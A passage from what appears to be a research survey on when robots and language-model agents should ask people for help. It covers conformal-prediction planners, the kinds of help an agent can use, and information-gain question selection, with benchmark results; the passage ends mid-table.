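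The closest competitor was a rule that uses the same scores, adding options from most to least probable until their total score exceeds a chosen level. The rule depends on accurate scores, and these are inaccurate. For the tests on real robots, Ren and colleagues set the level so that both methods produced correct plans equally often in simulation, then compared how much help the robot asked for under each method.

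| Task | Method | Correct plans (%) | Tasks completed (%) | Average set size | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food | Never asks | 41 | 38 | – | 0 |
| Sorting toy food | Cumulative rule | 76 | 72 | 2.04 | 72% of steps |
| Sorting toy food | KnowNo | 76 | 74 | 1.72 | 58% of steps |
| Kitchen tasks | Never asks | 62 | 51 | – | 0 |
| Kitchen tasks | Cumulative rule | 87 | 75 | 2.38 | 81% of tasks |
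| Kitchen tasks | KnowNo | 87 | 76 | 2.22 | 67% of tasks |

In the sorting task, a robot arm put away three items according to a person's preferences. The planner knew only some of these preferences, so some requests for help were unavoidable. The target success rate was 75%, and each method had 50 trials. KnowNo cut requests from 72% of steps to 58%, but the robot still needed help at least once in 92% of its trials.

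The kitchen robot produced a correct plan 87% of the time, against a target of 85%, but completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee covers the choice of action, and the robot sometimes failed to carry out the right one. It made 67 requests per 100 tasks and completed 25 more of them than it did when it never asked, or about 2.7 requests for each additional completed task. By the exchange rate in the previous section, asking this often is better than never asking if each request counts as a loss of less than about 0.37 of a completed task.

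When every instruction is ambiguous, a robot may have to ask for help most of the time. In one example, someone asks a two-armed robot to pass a mango without saying which side of the table they are on, and each arm can reach only one side. The planner, with a target of being right 85% of the time, was right 84% of the time and asked in 92% of cases. In ten trials on the real arms, the robot succeeded nine times and asked nine times.

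### Longer routes and unfamiliar buildings

The guarantee is harder to meet in navigation because routes vary in length and agents often work in buildings they have never seen. *ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) tested conformal prediction on four navigation agents that follow written directions, including directions from Room-to-Room. Its first calibration method treated every step as a separate example, and in most settings the candidate sets contained the correct move less often than intended.

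In some cases, the agent never asked. One common way to score a move is to add up the probabilities of all the moves the agent ranks above it, so the top-ranked move always scores 0. If the permitted error is 30% and the agent's top choice is correct on more than 70% of the calibration steps, the cut-off is also 0, and only the top choice remains at every junction. This may be acceptable for a single junction, but the errors add up over a whole route.

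Feliren and colleagues instead took the worst step of each route as its calibration score, much as KnowNo does for plans. They also made the cut-off depend on how confident the agent is. Under the simplest version, the agent keeps a move with probability $p$ if

$$1 - p \le \hat{q}\,(2 - p_{\max}),$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of its top choice. If $\hat{q}$ is 0.5 and the top choice has a probability of 0.9, the agent keeps only moves with a probability of at least 0.45. If the top choice has 0.4, it keeps moves down to 0.20. An uncertain agent therefore considers more alternatives. An operator can decide how many moves may remain before the agent asks.

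When calibration and test routes came from the same pool, coverage of whole routes was within 0.2 percentage points of the target on average, over 300 random splits. When Feliren and colleagues calibrated in seen buildings and tested in unseen ones, coverage of whole routes fell short. The average over individual steps still met every target they reported, but that is a much weaker result, because a ten-step route with one miss counts as 90% in the step average and as a failure for the whole route. The shortfall is unsurprising because the proof doesn't cover the move to new buildings, where a robot most needs to know when to ask.

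For language-model agents that work with software, confidence can also be accurate at each step but wrong about whether the whole run will succeed. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show this with a counterexample in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. They also tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a simple baseline that used only the number of steps taken. Averaging over the whole run hid overconfidence late in the run.

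### Getting smaller candidate sets from better scores

For a given set of scores, moving the cut-off to reduce requests for help also reduces coverage. To ask less often at the same coverage, a robot needs a planner that scores correct actions higher and wrong ones lower. Ren and colleagues saw the effect of poor scores when they replaced their language model, Google's PaLM 2, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The new model was biased towards the options labelled D and E, regardless of their content. It still produced correct plans 87% of the time, but the robot asked for help on 86% of tasks, up from 67%.

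Any improvement to the scores has to be finished before calibration and has to use different data. Otherwise the planner does better on the calibration tasks than it will on new ones, and the cut-off comes out too strict. Feliren and colleagues split their data for this reason when they trained a network to adjust the scores.

Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, had the language model reason about a task before scoring the options. They first gave it example tasks with the options people had marked as valid, and it explained why those options were right. These explanations went into a knowledge base of 400 tasks. When a new instruction arrives, the program finds the three most similar tasks and shows their explanations to the model, which then reasons about the new task and scores its options. Conformal prediction sets the cut-off as before.

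This can prevent questions that common sense could answer. If there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter, the model may use an explanation from an earlier task to infer that metal shouldn't go in a microwave. It then assigns nearly all the probability to the plastic bowl, and the robot goes ahead without asking. If there are two suitable plastic bowls, both remain in the set and the robot should ask. Liang and colleagues report that their method gives tighter bounds than KnowNo, with fewer unnecessary questions, but it requires the model to write out its reasoning before every decision.

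Liang and colleagues also point out that success and help rates can fail to reveal bad questions. Suppose someone asks for a soda and the candidate set contains Coke, Sprite and an apple. KnowNo's measures count this as a success because the set includes what the person wants, even though the robot would offer an apple as one of the choices. Liang and colleagues therefore measure how often the set exactly matches the valid options, how often the robot asks about a clear task (overasking), and how often it is wrong when it acts without asking (overstepping).

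Mullen and Manocha (2024), in *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment*, added a separate check on whether each action is possible and safe. They looked at whether the objects an action mentions are in the scene, and asked a language model whether the robot could carry the action out safely. They then multiplied the planner's score by the result. If the metal bowl scores 0.35 and the check gives it 0.1, its score falls to 0.035, below a cut-off of 0.30. In real-world tests, this reduced the help rate by more than 33% compared with earlier methods, at a success rate of 70%. The check can't settle a choice between two equally suitable bowls, because both are feasible.

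#### Training the planner to ask less

Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, went further and trained the language model itself to produce smaller sets. Ordinary fine-tuning makes the correct action more probable. They added a penalty for leaving a wrong action in the set beside the correct one:

$$L = -\log p_{\text{correct}} + \lambda\,\psi\,\max(0,\ p_{\text{rival}} - \delta).$$

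$\delta$ is the cut-off, $p_{\text{rival}}$ is the probability of the most likely wrong action, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The factor $\psi$ is close to 1 when the correct action's probability is above the cut-off and falls towards 0 when it is below. Suppose the cut-off is 0.30, the correct action has a probability of 0.45 and its rival has 0.35. The rival's probability exceeds the cut-off by 0.05, so training lowers it. If the correct action's probability is only 0.10, the penalty largely disappears and training focuses first on getting the action right. The cut-off changes as the model learns, so the program recalculates it at regular intervals.

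Developers calibrate the trained model in the usual way, so it has the same guarantee as KnowNo. Wang and colleagues tested a one-billion-parameter model in a simple grid world, on missions such as "put the yellow ball next to the red key". The planner chose from six basic actions at each step, with a target of 95% for whole missions.

| Planner | Help rate (% of steps) | Missions completed without help (%) | Correct plans (%) |
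|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.7 | 41.2 | 98.7 |
| With the added penalty | 9.7 | 49.8 | 98.7 |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced most of the reduction in help requests, and the added penalty removed about a quarter of those that remained. The penalty helped more at an 85% target, where the help rate fell from 3.7% to 1.0% of steps, and less at 96%, where it fell only from 14.4% to 13.3%. Both fine-tuned planners exceeded the 95% target by almost 4 points, so they were probably still asking more than necessary.

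Wang and colleagues also kept the old cut-off and tested 80 missions in a different grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. The penalty cut the help rate from 11.7% to 6.0% of steps, and plans were correct 98.1% of the time. This is encouraging because the guarantee doesn't apply after such a change. However, the missions were of the same four types as in training, and the planner received an exact text description of where everything was.

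#### Consulting another model before the user

*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the scores unchanged and adds a second model. The system translates an instruction such as "Pick up the red box and place it in storage" into a logical formula that specifies what a robot must do and in what order. It builds the formula piece by piece. When the first language model leaves more than one candidate for the next piece, the second model produces its own candidate set, and the system keeps only the candidates in both sets. It asks the user only if several remain. This reduced the share of formulas that needed the user's help at least once from 36.5% to 4%.

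The other model may eliminate the right answer. If each model's set contains the right answer 95% of the time, it could be in both sets as little as 90% of the time, so the calibration has to allow for misses by either model.

### Ambiguous instructions and weak planners

A candidate set can be large because the instruction is ambiguous or because the planner is poor at the task. KnowNo handles both cases in the same way. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) makes it possible to tell these causes apart by pairing each ambiguous instruction with a clear one for the same kitchen. It contains 1,000 such pairs, written with the help of language models and checked by hand. In one pair, the robot has to make coffee and pour it into "a ceramic mug" in the clear version and "a mug" in the ambiguous one, in a kitchen with a ceramic mug and a glass mug.

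The ambiguous instructions fall into three groups, based on what the robot needs to know to resolve them. In 42% of them, it needs to know the person's preference, such as which mug to use. In another 42.5%, common sense is enough, since a robot told to toast bread should know to use the toaster. The remaining 15.5% require safety knowledge, such as which plates can go in a microwave. Ideally, the robot would ask in every preference task and in none of the others.

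Ivanova and colleagues tested KnowNo, Mullen and Manocha's feasibility check, and LofreeCP, a conformal method that judges a model's confidence mainly by how consistently it answers when asked the same question repeatedly. They calibrated each method on 100 examples with a target of 80% and tested it on 800. They did not test introspective planning or CoFineLLM. The help rates below are percentages of tasks.

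| Method and language model | Clear tasks (%) | Preference (%) | Common sense (%) | Safety (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect asking | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| KnowNo, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KnowNo, Llama-2-7B | 58 | 56 | 54 | 56 |
| KnowNo, Llama-3-8B | 52 | 50 | 52 | 52 |
| Feasibility check, Llama-3-8B | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| LofreeCP, GPT-4 | 22 | 18 | 27 | 19 |
| LofreeCP, Llama-2-7B | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |

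The help rate depended almost entirely on the method and the language model, and hardly at all on whether the instruction was ambiguous. KnowNo never asked for help with the two GPT models, probably because those models assigned nearly all the probability to one option. With the small Llama models, it asked about half the time on both clear and ambiguous tasks. So on this benchmark, large candidate sets reflected the planner's weakness rather than ambiguity in the instruction.

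The sets were not very accurate either. Ivanova and colleagues looked for keywords from the intended action in the remaining options. With KnowNo, they found at most 36% of the keywords in clear tasks and 32% in preference tasks, far below the 80% target. This is consistent with KnowNo's guarantee, which doesn't ensure that the model proposes the right action. When the model fails to write a good option, "an option not listed here" counts as correct, but that phrase contains none of the keywords.

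Some of the benchmark's figures are hard to reconcile. A planner that always acted on its single best option scored 0% on the keyword measure for every model, but another that also gave a single option and labelled it "certain" or "uncertain" scored 69% on clear tasks with GPT-4. Another measure suggests that the ambiguous version had the larger KnowNo set in 27% of pairs with GPT-3.5, which doesn't fit a help rate of zero. The small differences between methods are therefore not reliable. The language models date from 2023 and 2024, and the test gave them only a list of objects, without images or a scene graph (a record of how the objects relate to one another).

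Ivanova and colleagues repeated KnowNo's kitchen experiment with GPT-3.5 and got a success rate of 79% and a help rate of 85%. They count only 170 of the 300 tasks as ambiguous. If the help rate applied to all 300 tasks, the robot asked for help in 255, including at least 85 of the 130 clear ones. The robot met its target largely by asking too much. By comparison, Ivanova and colleagues note that clarifications make up about 11% of the interaction when people give each other instructions.

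The difficulty arises with camera images as well as text. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, the robots' models relied on cues in the wording of a question instead of what the images showed.

When a robot asks for help because of its own limitations, the request can still be worth making, since the person often knows the right action. Training can make such requests rarer, as it did in *CoFineLLM*, but a robot cannot learn from general training which of two mugs its owner wants today.

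## What kinds of help an agent can receive and use

In KnowNo, the helper picks an action from a short list. Other helpers steer the robot, describe a route or open a door. The table orders these kinds of help by how much they leave the agent to do, with examples for the agent looking for a towel in the kitchen.

| Kind of help | Example | What the helper must know | What the agent must be able to do |
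|---|---|---|---|
| Taking over control | Steering the agent to the kitchen | The way to the kitchen and how to steer | Carry on from where the helper stops |
| Naming the next action | "Turn right" | The best move from the agent's exact position and heading | Carry out one familiar action |
| Describing the next few steps | "Turn 60 degrees right, go forward, turn left" | The start of a route from that exact position | Turn words into actions and keep track of which ones it has done |
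| Giving a route to a waypoint | "Follow the hallway to the coffee table" | One useful route that starts nearby | Recognise landmarks and the end of the route |
| Marking the target in view | An outline around the towel | What the target looks like | Find a way to the marked spot |
| Describing the present place or the goal | "The towel is beside the oven" | Where the agent or the target is, but no route | Match the description to what it sees and plan a route |
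| Physical help | Opening the kitchen door | What is in the way | Explain the problem and notice when it is gone |

In *Ask4Help*, the helper took over from the agent. In *Just Ask*, it named the next action, and in *Good Time to Ask*, it marked the target's pixels in the camera image. The helpers in *Help, Anna!* gave routes, but they knew only some of them.

Help near the top of the table is easy for the agent to use, but it soon goes out of date. "Turn right" may be wrong once the agent has moved, so the helper has to know exactly where the agent is and which way it is facing. Someone in another room can say that the towel is beside the oven, and this stays true wherever the agent goes. But only an agent that can recognise an oven and find its way to a kitchen can use this help.

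Physical help comes last because the agent still does all the navigation. It also solves a problem that information can't, since a robot without an arm can't open a door however much information it has about the building.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that a helper with imperfect knowledge can still be useful if it has some advantage over the agent, such as common sense or more experience navigating buildings.

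### Taking over compared with giving advice

A helper who takes over avoids the risk that the agent will misunderstand instructions. To find out how much misunderstanding mattered in the towel task, Nguyen and colleagues compared their usual helper, who describes the next four actions in words, with one who carries out those actions for the agent, either with or without describing them.

| What the helper does | Training iterations | Success in seen environments (%) | Success in unseen environments (%) |
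|---|---|---|---|
| Takes over, without words | 70,000 | 51.1 | 32.2 |
| Takes over, with words | 100,000 | 52.1 | 34.6 |
| Only advises | 100,000 | 52.1 | 34.5 |

Advice alone worked as well as the same advice with the teacher also moving the agent. The two versions differed only in testing, because in training the teacher moved the agent for four steps after every request in both. The agent must have followed the advice almost without error, which is plausible when a fixed template produces every sentence.

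It is less obvious why words should help an agent that doesn't have to act on them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the words give the navigation network extra information, but they didn't test how. The words may help because they remain in front of the request after the four steps, so the agent still has a record of which way the helper was leading it. They may also make the network less likely to learn the correct actions by memorising the building, because in training the words account for those actions after each request for help.

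Longer training, rather than the words, may explain some or all of the gain of 2.4 percentage points in unseen environments. Success in seen environments took a long time to level off, so the researchers compared agents with success rates within half a percentage point of each other on a separate validation set, also from seen environments. The agents that received words needed 30,000 more training iterations to reach that level.

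### Choosing between sound and an instruction

Ordinary language is harder to follow than a template. *AVLEN* (Paul, Roy-Chowdhury and Cherian, 2022) shows how much this can matter. Its agent, like the one in *CAVEN*, has to find the source of a sound. The sound lasts about 15 seconds on average and often stops before the agent arrives.

The agent has three policies. One navigates by sound and camera images, and another follows written instructions such as "Walk down the hallway". The third, a help-request policy, chooses between them. If it chooses to request an instruction, the agent follows that instruction for three steps, and then the help-request policy chooses again. The agent learns this choice by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for each request and an allowance of three requests per episode.

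Because the agent can ask for help anywhere, Paul and colleagues couldn't rely on a fixed collection of instructions. Instead, they used the directions in Room-to-Room to train a program that describes the next four steps of the shortest path in words. For comparison, they also tried giving the agent the correct actions instead of an instruction.

Without help, the agent found 33.9% of sounds of a kind it had heard in training and 24.8% of new ones. The table gives its success rates with help.

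| When the agent asked | Known sounds, instruction (%) | Known sounds, correct actions (%) | New sounds, instruction (%) | New sounds, correct actions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.5 | 39.8 | 23.5 | 29.6 |
| Every 15 steps | 33.2 | 38.8 | 22.1 | 28.6 |
| When uncertain | 34.2 | 41.3 | 24.9 | 31.4 |
| When the learned policy chose | 36.1 | 48.2 | 26.2 | 36.7 |

Correct actions raised success on known sounds by 14 points, but instructions based on the same shortest path raised it by only 2. The test had 1,000 episodes, so the 2-point gain could be due to chance. Instructions given at random or fixed times were no better than no help.

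Paul and colleagues conclude that the agent needs to get better at following language, but they acknowledge that the generated instructions can be irrelevant, ambiguous or wrong. The experiment can't distinguish bad instructions from good ones that the agent misread, but either way, the agent missed out on most of what the helper knew.

Good timing also helped more when the agent could use the answer. On known sounds, the learned policy beat the uncertainty rule by 7 points when the help was correct actions and by 2 when it was instructions. With the uncertainty rule, the agent tended to use up its three requests early, while with the learned policy it spread them over the episode.

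Help mattered most once the agent could no longer hear its target. When it was given correct actions, the agent reached a known sound after the sound had stopped in 36.0% of episodes, up from 21.5%. This increase accounts for the entire gain in success.

### Asking about the place, the goal or a subgoal

An agent may not know where it is or where to go. In *A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information*, Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé (2021) let the agent choose what to ask about. For example, a robot that has to find a newly bought rice cooker can ask about the goal and learn that the cooker is in the kitchen, next to a sink. It can also ask about its current location and learn that it is in the living room, next to a couch. If the task is still too hard, it can ask for a subgoal, such as finding the statue in the hallway.

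The agent makes decisions at two levels. A navigation policy, trained in advance and then frozen, chooses the movements. Above it, a help-request policy makes one of five choices at each step:

1. Ask about the present place.
2. Ask about the goal.
3. Ask for a subgoal.
4. Let the navigation policy make a move.
5. Declare the current goal finished.

The agent keeps its goals in a stack, with the current one on top. If its goal is a rice cooker and it receives a statue as a subgoal, it adds the statue to the top of the stack, and the navigation policy works only on reaching the statue. When the agent declares that subgoal finished, it removes the statue from the stack, and the rice cooker becomes the current goal again. The agent has to judge whether it has arrived, so it may drop a subgoal too early.

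A scripted oracle gives the answers. It places each subgoal about halfway along the shortest path to the current goal, up to a maximum distance. If the subgoal is only one move away, the oracle describes that move instead.

#### How much each kind of answer helped

The experiments used Matterport3D buildings, but the agent received lists of features instead of images. In the first stage of training, each list gave the room's name and up to 20 objects within 5 m, with their distances and directions. To imitate a robot that sees less well in a real house, Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé then removed the name of the agent's current room and all but the 100 most common of about 1,000 object types. The agent could get the full list for its current location or the goal by asking about that place.

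The agent received a penalty of 0.01 for each move or request, and a penalty for stopping in the wrong place equal to the number of moves still needed to reach the goal. Stopping one move short carried the same penalty as making 100 requests, so the agent had good reason to ask. An episode succeeded only if it ended at the exact goal location known to the oracle.

| Help | Seen building, new starting room (%) | Seen building, new type of object (%) | Unseen building (%) |
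|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 16.4 | 3.0 |
| Goal described once | 67.2 | 56.6 | 9.7 |
| Present place described at every step | 77.9 | 30.6 | 4.1 |
| Both descriptions | 97.8 | 81.7 | 9.4 |
| All three kinds, mostly at random times | 78.8 | 68.5 | 12.7 |
| All three kinds, when the learned policy chose | 85.8 | 78.2 | 19.8 |
| The same, with perfect navigation to subgoals | 94.3 | 95.1 | 92.6 |

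In a familiar building, a description is often enough because the agent has learned how the rooms connect. Describing the agent's current location helped more when the object was of a familiar type, and describing the goal helped more when the type was new. In an unseen building, subgoals show the agent how to reach a cooker, which it can't work out just from knowing that the cooker is next to a sink in the kitchen. With the learned policy, the agent requested about 3.5 times as many subgoals in unseen buildings as in seen buildings with new types of object.

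The learned policy averaged 2.1 requests per episode about its current location, 1.0 about the goal and 1.7 for a subgoal. It asked about the goal at the start and requested most subgoals in the middle, after trying to reach the main goal without them. In unseen buildings, it scored 7 points higher than an agent that made the same number of each kind of request at mostly random times. Matching the help to the request also mattered. When the oracle chose the kind of help at random, success in unseen buildings was 16.1%, even though the policy had trained with that oracle.

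The agent still failed in four out of five episodes in unseen buildings, mainly because it couldn't reliably reach the subgoals. With a navigator that always reached them, it succeeded 92.6% of the time, using about six subgoals per episode and neither kind of description. The agent in *Help, Anna!* had the same weakness.

More help can partly make up for a weak navigator. When the agent could also ask for a subgoal of its subgoal, success in unseen validation buildings rose from 21.6% to 33.5%, but requests for subgoals rose from 1.7 to 5.0 per episode. In seen buildings with a new starting room, the same option lowered success from 86.9% to 83.2%, because the agent asked for subgoals when a description of its surroundings would have been more useful.

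### Current models and ordinary directions

Recent multimodal models have much less trouble following ordinary directions. *Ask to Evolve*, published in October 2026, describes EVOLIFE, a navigation system in which a large multimodal model chooses the movements and writes its own questions. A second copy of the model, in a separate session, acts as the helper. The helper has the map, the agent's position, the target's location and the shortest route, but it replies only in words, using directions and landmarks. The agent can ask up to ten times per task.

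The main comparison used 100 Room-to-Room tasks in a simulator where the agent moves freely instead of jumping between viewpoints. On a second visit, the agent repeated the task with its records from the first visit but couldn't ask questions.

| Model | Condition | Success (%) | Movement steps | Questions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | First visit, no questions | 86 | 94 | 0 |
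| GPT-6 Astra | First visit, with questions | 100 | 70 | 1.66 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Second visit, no questions | 100 | 54 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | First visit, no questions | 55 | 137 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | First visit, with questions | 98 | 118 | 3.21 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | Second visit, no questions | 99 | 69 | 0 |

With about three questions per episode, the weaker model did better than the stronger model did without help. It cost $0.03 per episode to run, not counting the helper, compared with $1.22 for the stronger model. However, the agent and the helper were copies of the same model, which may have made the answers unusually easy for the agent to understand.

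Many of the agent's questions were about whether it had arrived. To see what the other answers contributed, the researchers made the GPT-6 Astra agent stop the first time it asked for confirmation of arrival. Its success rate on Room-to-Room was then 90%, only 4 points higher than without any questions. But the earlier answers made its routes more direct. A score combining success and directness was 74.0, compared with 63.7 without questions and 82.2 with all the answers.

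Confirmation mattered even more in one object-search test, where the agent had to stop within 0.25 m of an accepted viewpoint. Success fell from 100% to 69% when the agent had to stop the first time it asked for confirmation. A yes or no is easy to interpret, but to give one reliably at that distance, the helper must know precisely where the agent and the target are, which a person watching through the robot's camera might not.

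The system also ran on a real robot, which made three trips on one floor of a building. It first travelled about 87 m from room 625 to an elevator, asking for directions on the way. The door to the room was open when the robot left but closed when it returned. The robot asked a person nearby to open it, checked new camera images to confirm the way was clear, and went in. The person didn't need a map or any knowledge of the robot's route. All three trips succeeded, but three are too few to estimate a success rate.

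### Keeping an answer for later

How an agent should store an answer depends on how long the answer stays true. Directions such as "turn left, go forward" apply only from one position, so the agent in the towel task put them in front of its request. The agent looking for a rice cooker replaced its old description of the goal with the new one and added each description of its surroundings to a record of its observations.

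Other answers are facts that stay true as the agent moves. If a robot learns that the washing machine is a white-grey front-loader, it can use that description in any room. To benefit from stored facts, an agent has to check them before it asks again. *Asking Before Acting* (2023) proposes that agents built on language models ask only when they can't work out the answer from earlier information.

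An answer such as "the bedroom is through this archway" makes sense only with a location, so EVOLIFE ties answers to places. Each record can contain a position on a saved map, a name and description, a list of objects, images in four directions, the related questions and answers, and the time. The agent can search these records by name or object, look at the old images, and plan a route back. It can also correct a record or mark it as out of date.

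Stored answers change when a request is worth making. Ognibene, Patania and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOP*, propose a framework for agents that learn through dialogue, and it takes into account how the cost of gaining knowledge is spread over later tasks in the same environment. In terms of the basic rule, if an answer remains useful for $n$ tasks and raises the chance of success by the same amount in each, the agent should ask when

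$$n\,(p_1 - p_0) > c.$$

Suppose success earns a reward of 1, a request carries a penalty of 0.1, and the answer raises the chance of success by 0.04 per task. Asking is worthwhile only if the answer helps with at least three tasks, where the total expected gain is 0.12. An agent trained only on reward from the current episode has no incentive to ask such a question.

EVOLIFE's second visits show that an agent can repeat a task without asking again. They are weaker evidence that old answers help with new tasks, because the agent was retracing a route that had already led it to the right place. The agent's records also included maps, images and its earlier path, and the researchers didn't test a second visit with only the answers removed from those records.

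In GOAT-Bench, a harder test, the agent carried out series of searches in the same building, averaging about seven per series, and could keep its records from one search to the next. It completed every search in 47 of 50 series and asked 1.18 questions per search, compared with 2.15 in a set of separate object searches. Reusing what it had learned may have reduced the number of questions, but some searches in the series came with a detailed description or a photograph of the target, which would also have left the agent with less to ask.

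## Choosing which question to ask

An agent that can phrase its own questions has to decide what to ask as well as when. A robot told to bring a cup can ask what the cup looks like, which room it is in, how to get there, or whether the cup in front of it is the right one. How useful each answer is depends on what the robot already knows and what it can do with the answer.

### Measuring how much an answer tells the agent

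Expected information gain is the average amount by which an answer reduces the entropy of the agent's beliefs:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = H[p(S)] - \mathbb{E}_a\big[H[p(S \mid q, a)]\big].$$

Here $S$ is the target, $q$ is the question and $a$ is the answer. Using base-2 logarithms gives entropy in bits. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when yes and no are equally likely.

Suppose a robot knows of four cups, all equally likely to be the right one, so the entropy is 2 bits. Two are on the upper shelf and two on the lower, and each has a different colour. If the robot asks which shelf the cup is on, two cups remain and the entropy falls to 1 bit, a gain of 1 bit. If it asks what colour the cup is, only one remains, a gain of 2 bits. If the two questions are equally burdensome, the colour question is better.

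Different penalties for asking can reverse this. If the penalty is 0.1 for the shelf question and 0.3 for the colour question, the robot gets 10 bits per unit of penalty from the first and 6.7 from the second. It should ask about the shelf and then, for another 0.1, whether the cup is on the left or the right. Those two questions identify the cup for a total penalty of 0.2 instead of 0.3. If the penalty for the colour question is only 0.15, the robot should ask that instead.

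Choosing questions by gain per unit of penalty makes sense only if the robot can keep asking. Suppose it has one question left and a success is worth 1. Asking about the shelf gives it an even chance of picking the right cup, so its expected score is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 after the penalty for asking. The robot should ask about the colour instead, because that has a larger penalty but ensures that it picks the right cup, for a score of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

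*CLARINET* (2024), a system that asks questions to find an item in a collection, uses an equivalent formula that also covers unreliable answers. The gain is the entropy of the answer minus the entropy the answer would still have if the target were known. The second term is zero if the helper is always right about the shelf. If the helper names the wrong shelf 10% of the time, the second term is 0.47 bits, and the gain falls from 1 bit to 0.53 bits.

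More information doesn't always lead to a better decision. If the robot asks whether the cup is the red one, it gains 0.81 bits, less than from the shelf question. But a yes identifies the cup and a no leaves three, so the robot's chance of then guessing correctly is 0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.5, the same as after the shelf question. *CLEAT* (2026), a method for training agents to ask clarifying questions, distinguishes information gain from decision value in this way. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) treats information gain as the special case of the value of information in which asking carries no penalty and the agent's only aim is to reduce its uncertainty.

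An agent with a task to complete should estimate the expected gain in task value from each question it could ask, subtract the burden of asking it, and choose the question with the highest result. *Value of Information* (2026) applies this rule to conversations between people and agents, and its agent stops asking when no question's expected gain outweighs its burden.

All of these calculations need a list of candidates with probabilities. A robot in an unfamiliar house doesn't know how many cups there are, so navigation systems rely on substitutes.

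### Questions the agent can answer by looking

Some questions need no helper because the answer is already in the camera image. Taioli and colleagues built AIUTA, an agent that questions itself about what it sees before it asks the user anything. It combines a vision-language model, which looks at the images, with a language model, which writes the questions. The procedure starts when an object of the right category comes into view:

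1. The vision-language model describes the object.
2. The language model writes questions about missing details, such as what a picture shows, and the vision-language model answers them.
3. The language model turns each detail into a check, such as "Is the wall light-blue?" The vision-language model has to answer yes, no or "I don't know", and the language model removes details that are too uncertain.
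4. The language model scores how well the remaining description fits what the user has said about the target.

The agent stops at an object if the score is 7 or more, moves on without asking if it is below 5, and asks the user a question if it is in between. For example, the agent doesn't need to ask about a picture of a boat if the user has already said that the picture they want shows a family.

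The check in the third step divides the entropy of the probabilities of the three possible answers by its maximum, $\log 3$, and counts the answer as uncertain if the result is above 0.75. If the model gives probabilities of 0.60 for yes, 0.30 for no and 0.10 for "I don't know", the result is 0.82 and the detail is uncertain. If the probabilities are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the result is 0.56 and the detail stays.

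| Self-questioning | Skipping poor matches | Success (%) | Questions per successful episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 9.2 | 3.57 |
| No | Yes | 8.6 | 2.69 |
| Yes | No | 9.9 | 4.60 |
| Yes | Yes | 14.5 | 1.68 |

Neither part raised the success rate much by itself, probably because an agent can safely walk past a poor match only if its description of the object is reliable. The percentages fit a test of 152 episodes, in which the full system would have succeeded 22 times and the others 13 to 15 times. These counts are small, so the drop in questions is more convincing than the rise in success.

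On the full benchmark of 1,649 episodes, AIUTA succeeded in 6.7% to 14.4% of episodes, depending on whether the target object's category appeared in the training data of rival agents. The navigator it builds on, which is given only the category and asks no questions, almost never found the right object. AIUTA averaged 1.1 to 1.7 questions per episode, but Taioli and colleagues count questions only in successful episodes. This leaves out at least 85% of the episodes, which may be the ones in which the agent asked most.

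The user's answers also describe only the target. They can help the agent recognise the right picture, but they don't direct it to the room where the picture hangs.

### Description, route or confirmation

*VL-LN Bench* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also lets the agent ask for directions. Each episode takes place in a Matterport3D building, and the agent is initially told only the target's category, as in "Search for the chair". It can ask three kinds of question in its own words. If it asks for a description of the target, a language model answers from a record of the object's properties. If it asks for a route, a program describes the first 4 m of the shortest path, using nearby objects as landmarks. If it asks for confirmation that it has found the target, the answer is yes if the target is in the centre of its view and within 3 m.

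The benchmark includes 41,891 example routes for training, produced by a program that explored by repeatedly choosing a place at the edge of the area it had seen. It usually chose the nearest one, but 10% of the time it chose the one closest to the target. The program asked about a random property of the target at the start, such as its colour, and asked for confirmation whenever an object of the right category came into view. It asked for a route when it chose the place closest to the target, so the answer matched its next movement. A model trained on these examples can learn to follow directions but gets no practice comparing the value of different questions.

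Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on a subset of these routes and tested it on 500 episodes with different limits on the number of questions it could ask.

| Question limit | Success (%) | Questions per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 18.6 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 18.2 | 1.74 |
| 5 | 20.2 | 1.76 |

A similar model trained without questions succeeded in 14.2% of episodes. Allowing one question, which was usually about a single property, added almost nothing. Success rose most when the agent was allowed a second question and could also ask for directions or confirmation. The later differences are probably noise, since raising the limit from 4 to 5 led to only about ten more questions in 500 episodes but ten more successes.

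Huang and colleagues summarise the table by averaging the improvement over the zero-question result across limits of one to five questions, which gives 2.76 points. Agents that improve early score higher on this measure, since a gain from the first question counts at all five limits.

Asking questions helped the model about as much as having a good description. With a full description of the target but no replies to its questions, the model succeeded in 21.8% of episodes. With both the description and the replies, it succeeded in 25.0%, and 73% of its failures came from overlooking the target or stopping at the wrong object. People who navigated a sample of 100 episodes, with another person answering their questions, succeeded in 93% and asked two questions on average. The model asked about as many, so the number of questions can't explain the gap between its success rate and theirs.

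*SAIN* tests each kind of question separately on the same benchmark. Its agent has no training for the task. It stores descriptions as facts about the target, uses directions to favour certain corridors on its map, and uses confirmations to accept or reject an object.

| Questions allowed | Success (%) | Questions per episode |
|---|---|---|
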